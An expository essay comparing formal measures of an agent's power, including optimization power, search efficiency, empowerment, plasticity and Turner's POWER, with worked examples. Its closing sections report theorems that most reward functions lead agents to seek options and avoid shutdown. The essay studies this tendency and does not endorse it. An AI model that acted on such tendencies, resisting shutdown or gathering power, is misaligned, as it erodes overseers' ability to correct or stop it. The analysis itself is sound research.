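Measuring optimization power requires knowing the agent's preferences, and a careless guess at them can make any outcome look like an achievement. If someone flips a coin 30 times and then supposes that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, that mind is credited with 30 bits of optimization power. To prevent this, Yudkowsky requires a claim about a mind's wishes and power to shorten the description of later events by enough to make up for the claim's own length. "It wanted this sequence" fails this test because it takes as long to state as the sequence itself and doesn't help predict the next 30 flips.

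Hanson pointed out that we can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal unless we restrict the possible preferences in advance. Yudkowsky answered that most agents' preferences last longer than the period between our observations, and that similar agents tend to want similar things, so we can infer a goal from earlier behaviour and test it against later behaviour. Another suggestion was to try every possible goal and keep the one with the highest score, but its proposer saw that this would tend to show that everyone wants the laws of physics to hold and succeeds perfectly. Some other measures avoid the problem by not using preferences.

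Even when agents' preferences are known, this measure can compare them strangely. A person who wants nothing more than to watch television at home achieves their favourite outcome every evening and may score very high, while a reformer with far more influence may score low because the reforms they want are nearly impossible.

A high score is not always evidence that an agent was involved, because the evidence also depends on how likely the result would be with an agent. *Measuring Optimization Power* argues that highly optimized events are strong evidence of optimization, but a reader found an exception. If any agent able to affect the result would have scored at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an agent, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

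### From rankings to amounts

A ranking records that one outcome is better than another but not how much better. Armstrong objected that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better, and that a machine that found it would be nothing to fear. One reply was that the small gain is due to the problem itself. If solutions have values from 0 to 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reply is correct, but it implies that the number of bits does not measure how much difference the agent has made by its own standards.

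Yudkowsky also described a version that uses a utility function and scores plans instead of outcomes. The score depends on the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's. When the keepers want an exact setting, B's best plan is one of eight and scores 3 bits. A's pump switch does nothing, so two of A's eight plans are equally good and A scores 2 bits. When the keepers want only the gate and the lamp on, both score 2 bits. Reliability no longer affects the score, so B would get the same results if each device obeyed only 51% of the time, because the same plans would still be best.

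In 2023 a small group of researchers tried to find a measure that would do for optimization what entropy does for information. They compared a default distribution of outcomes with the distribution that an action produces, and they wrote down six formal requirements for the score:

- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities or utilities cause only small changes in the score.
- Scaling: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
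- Translation: adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing.
- Zero: the score is 0 if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
- Monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
- Linearity: if an action gives one distribution with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ, its score is the average of their scores with the same weights.

The second and third requirements are there because a utility function has no natural unit or zero. An informal seventh requirement is that the measure should be interesting and not weird, where "interesting" means that it should offer insights that are hard to get from the utility function itself.

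They then proved that the six formal requirements leave almost no freedom. Linearity means that the score of a distribution is an average of scores for single outcomes. By monotonicity, those averages must rank distributions exactly as expected utility does. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two scales with this property can differ only in their zero and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The zero requirement fixes the zero at the default, so the score must be

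(expected utility after the action − expected utility by default) ÷ unit.

The unit could be, for example, the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. The result is an impossibility only in a loose sense, because many measures satisfy all six requirements. But these measures amount to the gain in expected utility, which the group did not find interesting. The proof does not rule out a unit that depends on the default and the utilities in a subtler way and would reveal something new.

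Any other kind of measure must therefore drop a requirement. Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, keeps scaling, translation and linearity but fails the zero requirement, monotonicity and continuity. It fails the zero requirement because of luck, as with the empty pumping station. It fails monotonicity because a gamble with lower expected utility can score higher. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, getting the middle one for certain scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. An even gamble between the best and the worst averages 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is 2 instead of 3. The measure fails continuity because of ties. If the middle outcome's utility rises gradually from 3 to 4, the score for the best outcome stays at 1.58 bits until the two are equal and then drops to 0.58.

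A version with utilities measures utility upward from the worst outcome and takes the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. It fails the same three requirements, and adding an impossible outcome can remove nearly all the influence of the utilities. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome contributes 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. If we add an outcome of utility −1,000 that has no chance of happening, the best outcome's score rises to 1.58 bits, almost exactly what the ranking alone would give.

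John Wentworth showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to making outcomes as short as possible to describe in a suitable code, one that gives shorter descriptions to better outcomes. Using this to convert utilities into bits fails the scaling requirement, because each extra unit of expected utility saves exactly one bit, so doubling all the utilities doubles the savings. Alex Altair's suggestion, adapted to this problem, is to divide the gain in expected utility by the size of the default expected utility, but this fails the translation requirement. If the exact setting is worth 1 to Keeper A and everything else is worth 0, A scores (0.5 − 0.125)/0.125 = 3. Adding 1 to both utilities lowers the score to 0.375/1.125, or a third.

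Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up linearity instead. It asks for the least disturbance of the default that would produce a result at least as good as the one the agent achieved, so an agent gets no credit for upheaval that wasn't needed. The amount of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is the default probability of each outcome and q is its probability after the disturbance. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance that would make things as good as the default again. For the keepers, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the results are:

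| Measure | Gate and lamp on: A | Gate and lamp on: B | Exact setting: A | Exact setting: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimization power (bits) | 2 | 1.62 | 1.5 | 2.19 |
| Gain in expected utility | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.375 | 0.604 |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance (bits) | infinite | 1.06 | 0.46 | 1.16 |

All three measures put A ahead for the first goal and B ahead for the second, but they give different sizes for the gap. Garrabrant's formula gives A an infinite score because A makes failure impossible, and the divergence is infinite whenever q is zero for an outcome that could happen by default. A would score 2 bits if p and q were swapped.

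The zero and monotonicity requirements are themselves open to doubt. Suppose someone wants only money and could either take a menial job or, for less money, rob a stranger and escape. Under these requirements, the job must score higher, although the robbery may be much harder to achieve. Altair holds that optimization concerns only movement up a ranking, and that agents need utilities for the separate task of choosing between uncertain results. Rankings also have a drawback, which Mateusz Bagiński points out in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024): ranks can't be added up over the steps of a history. One has to choose a particular step instead, such as the median or the worst.

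### Comparing an organism with a blind search

Biologists face the baseline problem in a practical form when they ask how much better an organism does than chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare the cost of reaching a goal with what a blind search for the same goal would cost. Their search efficiency is

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent),

where τ_agent is the organism's expected cost of reaching a goal state and τ_blind is the expected cost for a random walk. The cost may be time, energy or anything else the organism spends. K is 0 for an organism that does no better than chance, and each extra unit means a tenfold saving, or 3.32 bits. Unlike optimization power, K includes resources from the start. If the keepers could try repeatedly for an exact setting, a blind search would need eight tries on average, A would need two and B about 1.37. K would be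 0.60 for A and 0.77 for B.

The first biological case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its length. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the time a blind search would take as L²/D, where L is the distance and D describes how fast randomly moving cells spread out. If D is between 30 and 40 square micrometres per minute, the blind search takes 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the amoeba's time at about 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times as efficient as the blind search and gives a K between 2.18 and 2.30. They note that another common formula, L²/2D, would halve the blind search time and lower K by 0.3.

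L²/2D is the average time a random walker on a line takes to get a distance L from its start in either direction. Finding a patch of food on one side would take longer, so the estimate is cautious. The figure of 100 seconds, however, may be too low, which would make K too high. The same paper reports that the amoeba pushes out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres about every 15 seconds. If each protrusion carries the cell forward by no more than its own length, the journey takes about 500 seconds, and K falls to between 1.5 and 1.6.

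The second case is a flatworm in a solution of barium chloride, which destroys its head. Within 37 days the worm grows a new head that tolerates the chemical, and the activity of about 2,700 of its gene transcripts changes. To estimate how long a blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of these 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each test a new combination every 30 hours, testing all of them takes about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm takes 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, which gives a K of about 21.

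The paper calls this a minimum because a search through more genes would take even longer. But the calculation assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations work, K drops from 21 to about 15. The calculation also assumes that a cell with nine of the ten changes is no better off than a cell with none. If each correct change instead helped a little and the cells could keep it, the search would be much faster. In each 30-hour round, 100,000 cells are more than enough to test all 2,700 single changes, so ten rounds would find all ten correct changes in 12.5 days, which is faster than the worm. This search is very simple, although it isn't blind in the paper's sense because it keeps what works. Legg's objection therefore applies to K as well, because most of the 21 orders of magnitude could come from the structure of the problem and not from any sophistication in the worm.

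Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K "is only as good as the null model" of blind search, but they argue that researchers must at least state their assumptions to use it. The two cases do not yet support their aim of placing amoebas, flatworms and brains on a single scale, because the amoeba's blind search is a walk across a measured distance and the flatworm's is a count of hypothetical gene combinations. The difference of 19 between their scores therefore does not mean that a flatworm searches 10¹⁹ times as efficiently as an amoeba.

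## How many futures an agent can choose between

Empowerment measures how far an agent's choice of actions can determine the state that follows. It doesn't depend on the agent's preferences, as optimization power does, or on a model of blind search, as search efficiency does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed it as something that any organism could usefully seek when it has no particular task. More sugar lets a bacterium survive longer and reach more places, higher status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money lets a person do more things. Each of these gives the agent more options, which empowerment measures in bits.

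### Actions as messages

The definition comes from the theory of communication, with the agent as both sender and receiver. Each sequence of actions is a message. The state that the agent senses afterwards is the signal that arrives, possibly garbled. If the agent could work out from the signal which message it had sent, its actions made a difference. Empowerment is the largest mutual information between the two that any way of choosing actions could produce:

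E = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′|A)],

where A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state n steps later, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the possible sequences. H(S′) is large if the agent can bring about many different states. H(S′|A) is small if each sequence has a predictable result.

Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways an agent could choose its actions, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's habits. The lift counts towards a tenant's empowerment even if she always takes the stairs. This fits the idea that power is an ability, whether or not the agent uses it.

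In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, so H(S′|A) is zero and only H(S′) remains, which is highest when all the reachable states are equally likely. An agent that can reach N distinguishable states therefore has log₂ N bits of empowerment (Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment*, 2013).

Suppose a robot stands in a room of nine squares, three by three. A wall separates the left column from the middle one, with a gap only in the bottom row. At each step the robot can stay where it is or try to move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. From the top left corner it can only stay or go down, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. From the centre it can stay or move in three directions, which gives 2 bits. Longer horizons give these results:

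| Steps ahead | Squares reachable from the corner | Empowerment in the corner (bits) | Squares reachable from the centre | Empowerment in the centre (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 | 7 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.58 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 6 | 9 | 3.17 | 9 | 3.17 |

The robot has 25 possible sequences of two actions, but from the centre they lead to only seven squares. Sequences that end on the same square count as one future.

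### Noise and the two keepers

Keeper A has 2 bits of empowerment over the pumping station. If A chooses every setting of the gate and the lamp equally often, all eight outcomes are equally likely and H(S′) is 3 bits. Once we know what A chose, only the pump remains uncertain, so H(S′|A) is 1 bit and the difference is 2 bits.

For Keeper B, H(S′) is also 3 bits, but each device disobeys one time in ten. Given B's choice, the uncertainty about each device is 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.469 bits, so B's empowerment is 3 − 3 × 0.469 = 1.59 bits. This puts B below A, although B had more optimization power when the keepers wanted one exact setting. If B's devices obeyed 94% of the time, B would have 2.02 bits and overtake A.

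B's score doesn't mean that B can reliably pick one of three outcomes. The formula defines channel capacity, which is the rate at which a sender can transmit without error by using the channel many times and correcting mistakes. B chooses only once, so it can't correct mistakes.

Greater skill can raise an agent's empowerment, as better equipment can. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) reports a simulation of an agent that moves around a ring and sometimes slips. At three increasing skill levels, each with fewer slips than the last, the agent's median empowerment over two steps was 0.73, 1.00 and 1.34 bits.

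### How far ahead to look

The horizon can change which position scores higher, or remove the difference. With six steps, the robot can get from any square to any other, so every square scores 3.17 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which agents that can do everything from everywhere have no reason to prefer one place to another. Equal scores are a problem for a robot that uses empowerment to decide where to go, but they may be accurate as a measure of power, since a robot with that much time has the same options in the corner as in the centre.

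Measuring control over a short horizon can miss effects that depend on several actions together. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a world in which an agent enters 0 or 1 twice. The display stays at 0 until the end, then shows 1 if the two entries differ and 0 if they match. The first entry has no visible effect on the next step. If the first entry was random and the agent has forgotten it, the second doesn't help predict the final display. Each step therefore scores 0 bits, and so does their sum, even though the pair of entries scores 1 bit.

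The order of actions can also matter. In one version of Tsiokos's ring, the effect of a move depends on a phase that alternates at each step, so going left and then right can end differently from going right and then left. With a horizon of one step, this version and the ordinary one both score a median of 1.05 bits. With a horizon of two steps, the alternating version scores 1.66 and the ordinary one 1.12. Longer horizons add almost nothing, and by five steps the ordinary version's score falls to 1.07.

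A local score can reflect the wider surroundings, but not always. In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues found that squares in a ten-by-ten maze with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze tended to have higher empowerment. However, a trapdoor just past the horizon would not affect the score.

### Deciding in advance or along the way

The original definition is open-loop, so the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions before it starts. A closed-loop agent can look at what has happened and adjust. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides which way a lamp's switch works, and a sign then shows the result. If only the lamp's final state counts, a keeper who can read the sign before choosing has 1 bit, while one who must choose first has 0 bits, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever that keeper does.

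To give the second keeper credit, the messages have to be policies instead of fixed sequences, as Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, suggests. One policy is "use whichever position lights the lamp", and another is its opposite. Philippe Capdepuy chose a different method, directed information, which *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) sets beside the original definition. It adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation, given the observations before it:

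I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁).

Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most cases and would make the calculation much harder. They are right about the grid with a wall, where nothing random happens and the robot can work out before it starts everything it would learn on the way. As the lamp example shows, feedback matters when chance affects what happens and the agent can see the result in time to respond.

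Directed information also counts the whole series of observations, not just the last one. Someone who can set a lamp on or off at each of two steps has 1 bit of control over its final state but 2 bits over its history.

### Which part of the future counts

To calculate empowerment, we must decide which features of the future state to include. If we count only the pump, Keeper A has 0 bits and Keeper B has 0.53. If we count only the gate and the lamp, A has 2 bits and B has 1.06.

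Klyubin and colleagues count only differences in outcome that the agent itself can perceive. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leads to the same outcome if we look only at the book, but to different outcomes if we include how the hands feel. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect of this, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can detect it.

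They tested the effect of perception by placing a box in an open field of squares. With five steps, an agent in an empty field can reach 61 squares, which gives 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some routes and lowers the score near it to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, the score near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end on the same square with the box in different places, and these count as different outcomes. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the score returns to 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent moves the box just as much.

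Counting only what the agent perceives makes sense for a quantity meant to guide an animal, but it is harder to defend in a measure of power. A factory owner whose waste kills the fish in a distant lake has affected the lake, even if the owner never hears about it. Csaky therefore calculates two capacities, one over a chosen part of the world and one over what the agent observes of that part. The first can exceed the second by at most the information lost between that part of the world and the agent's observations.

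Including more of the future can also inflate the score. Salge and colleagues point out that if an agent's sensors recorded every action it had ever taken, each sequence of actions would lead to a different state, and every position would again score the same. In Belikov's example, a robot with a notebook can get the maximum score by writing down random symbols. The measure counts distinguishable futures whether or not the differences matter to anyone, so a board of toggles connected to nothing adds one bit per toggle.

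### Scores that have to be zero

Any measure of control should be 0 for a system that has no control. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating an agent eaten by a predator as if all its actions had the same effect, so its empowerment is 0. Tsiokos ran two further tests for false positives.

In one test, a simulated world kept changing but the agent had only one possible action. The agent's empowerment was 0 bits over one, two and three steps. This follows from the definition, since a sender with only one possible message can't convey any information, so the test mainly checks the calculation. It also rules out the common mistake of treating a system as in control because its state changes.

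In the other, more informative test, an outside schedule determined the next state, and the agent's actions had no effect. Modeling the schedule correctly, as part of the surroundings, gave an empowerment of 0 bits. Modeling it as the agent's own action gave 1 bit, although the world was the same. We can't use empowerment to determine who controls a variable, because we have to settle that before we calculate it.

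For the same reason, records of what an agent did are not always enough to measure its influence. A cockerel crows shortly before sunrise, so its crowing carries information about when the sun will appear. Waking it at midnight to make it crow would show that it has no influence over the sun. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, meaning that an experimenter sets the action and watches what follows, so that a common cause such as the time of day can't explain the link between them.

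### Control an agent has and control it believes it has

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects that the agent expects. If Keeper A wrongly believes that the pump's switch works, A has 3 bits of subjective empowerment and 2 bits of objective empowerment. Subjective empowerment can also be lower than objective empowerment, as when a passenger doesn't know that the emergency handle stops the train.

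Their example is a maze shaped like a T. An agent at the junction can go left, go right or go down to a cue. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, at random, and an arrow at the cue points to the cheese. Both arms are traps, so whatever the agent finds there is all it will ever observe. Wilson and colleagues calculate the empowerment one step ahead in three situations:

- At the start, the agent has 1 bit. Left and right both lead to cheese or a shock with equal probability, so they count as a single action, and the cue is the only alternative.
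- In a trap, it has 0 bits, because every action has the same result.
- After seeing the cue, it has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, because the three actions now lead to three different observations.

The starting position also shows why the definition needs a maximum. If the agent chose left, right and the cue equally often, action and observation would share only 0.92 bits. They would share the full bit if the agent chose the cue half the time.

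Wilson and colleagues say that subjective and objective empowerment coincide in this maze, because the agent has the right probabilities. But an onlooker who knew where the cheese was would calculate the agent's empowerment as 1.58 bits from the beginning, because each action has a definite result. Visiting the cue changes what the agent knows but not the maze. As with the rewired lift, whether the visit gives the agent more power depends on whether we count options that the agent can't yet tell apart. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that, on average, learning more about the current state never lowers an agent's empowerment.

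The score depends on what the agent observes, too. A standard software version of the maze also includes the agent's position in its observations, which makes the three actions distinguishable from the start. The score therefore starts at its maximum, and the cue cannot raise it.

Wilson and colleagues also separate potential empowerment, which depends on the options an agent has, from actual empowerment, which depends on the options it would take given what it wants. In an example they credit to Polani, a footballer with the ball has many options, but one who wants to score and is in front of an open goal will take only one. Similarly, an agent that loves cheese will always visit the cue and then the cheese, so its actual empowerment is 0. Potential empowerment fits the idea of power as an ability that can go unused, whereas actual empowerment would give the lowest scores to people who know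 exactly what they want.

Outside small examples, researchers can't list every action sequence and have to estimate empowerment from behaviour. One method that Belikov describes trains a model to guess which action led from one state to the next. The estimate is the average of

log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s),

where π is the probability with which the agent chooses the action and q is the probability that the model gives it after seeing the result. If a robot presses four buttons equally often and the model always gives the correct button a probability of 0.5, the estimate is −1 + 2 = 1 bit. With enough data, the estimate can only be too low, and it can be too low for two reasons. The model may be a poor guesser, or the robot may rarely use the options it has. A robot that presses the same button every time gets an estimate of 0, even if the other three buttons work.

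### The influence of the world on the agent

Information also flows from the world to the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) measures this flow by swapping actions and observations in the formula for directed information. An agent's plasticity is the largest influence that its observations can have on its actions, over a given set of environments. An agent that fixes all its actions in advance, such as a music box, has no plasticity, because nothing it observes changes what it does.

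The mathematics is the same for agent and environment, since each receives signals and responds with its own. An agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment over the agent, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity. When Alice has more chips, she can make more bets, so she has more ways to influence what Bob does.

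Abel and colleagues then prove that an agent can't maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity over the same period. Their sum is at most the number of bits that the agent's actions or its observations can carry, whichever is smaller. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, ten steps allow 10 bits in total. If the agent's actions account for all 10 bits of what it observes, its observations contain no new information for it to respond to.

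They illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a switch. In the room at one end, the switch does nothing and a coin toss sets the light, so the mouse receives the most new information. In the room at the other end, the switch controls the light completely. In the rooms between, the light depends partly on the switch and partly on chance.

The theorem applies to a specific agent in a specific environment, so it limits actual influence, not the potential influence that the keepers' scores measure. An agent can also be plastic in one period and empowered in the next, for instance by studying a map and then driving. Csaky derives a similar limit for a link of fixed capacity. If a diver and a ship can exchange only 100 bits, each bit used for the diver's influence on the ship leaves one fewer for the ship's influence on the diver.

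Unlike adaptability in the everyday sense, plasticity is zero for every agent in a deterministic environment, even an agent that steers around each wall, because the environment could not have sent it any other observations. Similarly, an agent with a deterministic policy, such as the cheese-loving agent, has zero actual empowerment. Abel and colleagues suggest that a variant based on the agent's memory or beliefs would avoid the odd result for plasticity. They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment, which would exclude the music box.

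### What other agents do

An agent's empowerment can change when somebody else behaves differently, even if the agent can still take the same actions. Suppose you and a neighbour each have a switch for the same hall lamp, which is lit when exactly one switch is up. If your neighbour never touches theirs, you have 1 bit of control over the lamp. If they flip theirs at random after you have chosen, you have 0 bits. You also have 0 bits if they watch you and always turn the lamp off again, although their behaviour is then perfectly predictable.

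In simulations in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, an agent lost empowerment when it interacted with another agent whose behaviour it could not predict accurately. Agents that maximised their own empowerment therefore avoided colliding with others.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) treat other agents' actions as interference on an agent's channel. Each agent works out the best way to send its own signal given the others' signals, and the calculation repeats until no agent can gain by changing only its own signalling. They applied this to two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent turns the hinge of one pendulum, and its score counts only that pendulum's angle.

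When each agent tried to raise its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one swung upright and stayed there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. Agents of similar strength could both get upright, though each then usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When the right-hand agent tried to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left one got upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so by itself. An agent's empowerment can therefore depend on another agent's aims as well as its strength.

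They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. When the agents followed only this tendency, the flock aligned and average empowerment fell, because each agent had less control over its own heading. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a flock of 100 with a single leader, all the other agents acted to empower the leader. They aligned with one another, and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

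These scores are approximations that assume small actions and bell-shaped randomness. They also treat other agents' actions as noise, which is more accurate for strangers than for partners. Keeper A would gain a third bit if a colleague with a working pump switch always followed A's instructions, but would gain nothing if we modelled the colleague's choices as random.

Agents can cooperate to raise their scores without achieving anything else. Belikov imagines two agents that take turns sending messages. If each agent has a different, predictable reply to each possible message, both can score the maximum, which is 3 bits per exchange when there are eight possible messages. They could continue indefinitely while affecting only each other's replies.

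## How well an agent would do with a goal drawn at random

Empowerment weights every distinguishable future equally, whereas Turner and colleagues give futures different values. They don't assume they know what the agent wants, so they draw the values at random, work out how well the agent could do, and average the results over all possible draws. This average is the agent's average-success power, and they call their version of it POWER.

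### The formula and its two corrections

A reward function gives each state a number. An agent that passes through a series of states collects the number for each one, discounted by a factor γ per step. For a reward function R, let V*(s) be the most that an agent could expect to collect from state s onward if it always chose perfectly. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution.

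The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. Without the subtraction, a hotel room would count toward the power of a guest whose stay ends this minute.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ corrects for the total weight that the discount factor γ gives to future rewards. Rewards from the next step onward have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This total is 1 if γ is 0.5 and 99 if γ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by the factor divides the weighted sum of rewards by this total, which gives a weighted average, so an agent that gets a reward of 1 at every future step scores 1 whatever the discount factor.

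Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever scores 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move immediately to either of two states and stay there gets the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3. With k such states, the score is k/(k + 1). Going from 8 to 16 states raises the score only from 0.889 to 0.941, whereas each doubling adds one bit of empowerment. An agent with no control also scores 1/2 rather than 0, because it still receives the reward of whatever happens.

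### The keepers with random rewards

If a keeper makes one choice and the pumping station stays in the resulting setting forever, every future step brings the same reward. The discount factor then cancels out, and POWER is the expected reward of the final setting. Suppose the eight outcomes have independent rewards, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

Keeper A has four choices for the gate and the lamp. The pump makes each choice lead to one of two equally likely outcomes, so the value of a choice is the average of two random rewards. The probability F(x) that such an average is at most x is 2x² for x up to 0.5, and 1 − 2(1 − x)² above that. The probability that all four averages are at most x is F(x)⁴, so the best of the four has an expected value of 1 − ∫₀¹ F(x)⁴ dx = 1 − 0.288 = 0.712.

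Keeper B can aim at the best of the eight outcomes, which is worth 8/9 on average. The eight rewards add up to 4 on average, which leaves 28/9 for the other seven, or 4/9 each. B gets the intended setting with probability 0.729 and one of the others with probability 0.271, so B secures

0.729 × 8/9 + 0.271 × 4/9 = 0.648 + 0.120 = 0.768.

This is a minimum, because B can sometimes do better by aiming at another outcome. Suppose "all on" is worth 0.90 and "all off" is worth 0.89. The settings one switch away from "all on" are worth 0.1 each, and those one switch away from "all off" are worth 0.8 each. B averages 0.70 by aiming at "all on" and 0.85 by aiming at "all off", because its most likely mistakes lose less value when it aims at "all off".

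B has more POWER than A, although A has more empowerment (2 bits, against 1.59 for B). Mistakes reduce POWER less than empowerment because a wrong setting still brings an ordinary reward. If B's commands to its devices worked only 85% of the time, B would still get at least 0.717, but its empowerment would fall to 1.17 bits.

POWER also counts the states an agent passes through before the final one. Suppose one traveller chooses between two towns for the spring, and that choice fixes which of two other towns they must live in afterwards. A second traveller can make the two choices separately. Each traveller can be in either of two towns at every stage, so each has 1 bit of empowerment over the final town. The second has more POWER because they can choose the better town each time. Turner and colleagues use a case like this to argue for their measure, though they accept that a version of empowerment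 covering whole histories might also handle it.

### How the discount factor and the distribution change the ranking

The discount factor γ can determine which of two positions scores higher. Suppose one tenant can choose among three flats for the first month but must then move permanently to an assigned flat. Another gets an assigned flat for the first month and then chooses permanently among three. With monthly steps and each flat's reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the first tenant scores (1 − γ) × 3/4 + γ × 1/2, and the second scores (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4. The first tenant is ahead by 0.70 to 0.55 when γ is 0.2, but the second is ahead by 0.725 to 0.525 when γ is 0.9.

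As γ approaches 1, the difference in POWER between two states disappears if the agent can easily move back and forth between them. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move from either state to the other in one step without fail, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A very patient agent can therefore lose much POWER in a single step only if it can't immediately undo that step.

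Changing the distribution of rewards can also reverse a ranking, even if neither keeper's switches change. Suppose any two outcomes that differ only in the pump's setting have the same reward. There are then four independent rewards, one for each combined setting of the gate and the lamp. Keeper A always gets the best of the four, which averages 0.8. If Keeper B aims at the best, B gets it with probability 0.81 and otherwise gets a reward that averages 0.4, so B's overall average is 0.724. Aiming elsewhere may help B a little, but it can't raise B's average to 0.8, because B always has some chance of ending up with a worse setting. A therefore ranks above B.

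In the extreme case, the distribution always gives a reward of 1 to being dead and 0 to everything else, so a dead agent has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that a living agent usually has more power than a dead one without relying on a single distribution.

### What the theorems prove

For each state, Turner and colleagues list every pattern of future visits that the agent's policies could produce. A pattern records which states the agent would visit, how often and how soon. State A's list contains a copy of state B's if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern on B's list into a pattern on A's. Turner and colleagues prove that A then has at least as much POWER as B for most reward distributions, at every discount factor.

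Any distribution of rewards has variants, formed by reassigning the rewards among the states. "Most" here means that, among all these variants, at least as many give the first state more POWER as give it less. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the variants, which the state with more options can win or tie but not lose.

A second theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world, each reachable only through that action. If the first part offers a copy of everything the second does, the first action is optimal at least as often, again counting variants. A third result covers agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent could settle permanently in any of several states, it tends to avoid any given one. Shutdown is often a single state that the agent can't leave, so these agents avoid it under most reward functions.

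The proof depends on a symmetry, which is easiest to see with three branches. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use a fragment of the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible assignments, listed here in the order ghost, cherry, apple:

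| Dying is best | Swap ghost and cherry | Swap ghost and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

Swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry turns every assignment that favours going left into one that favours going right. Repeating the swap restores the original, so two different assignments can't turn into the same one. At least as many assignments therefore favour going right as left. The second swap produces two more that favour going right, for a total of four, compared with two that favour going left.

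The same idea works for longer lists of options. Let s be the state with more options and s′ the other. Suppose that s′ nevertheless has more POWER under some distribution D, and let D* be D after the swap. Because s has a copy of every option that s′ has, s does at least as well under D* as s′ does under D. For the same reason, s does at least as well under D as s′ does under D*. Putting these together gives

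s′ under D* ≤ s under D < s′ under D ≤ s under D*.

The swap reverses the order, so every variant that favours s′ has a partner that favours s. In the first row of the table, before the swap, going left has a value of 10 and going right a value of 5, and the chain is 5 ≤ 5 < 10 ≤ 10.

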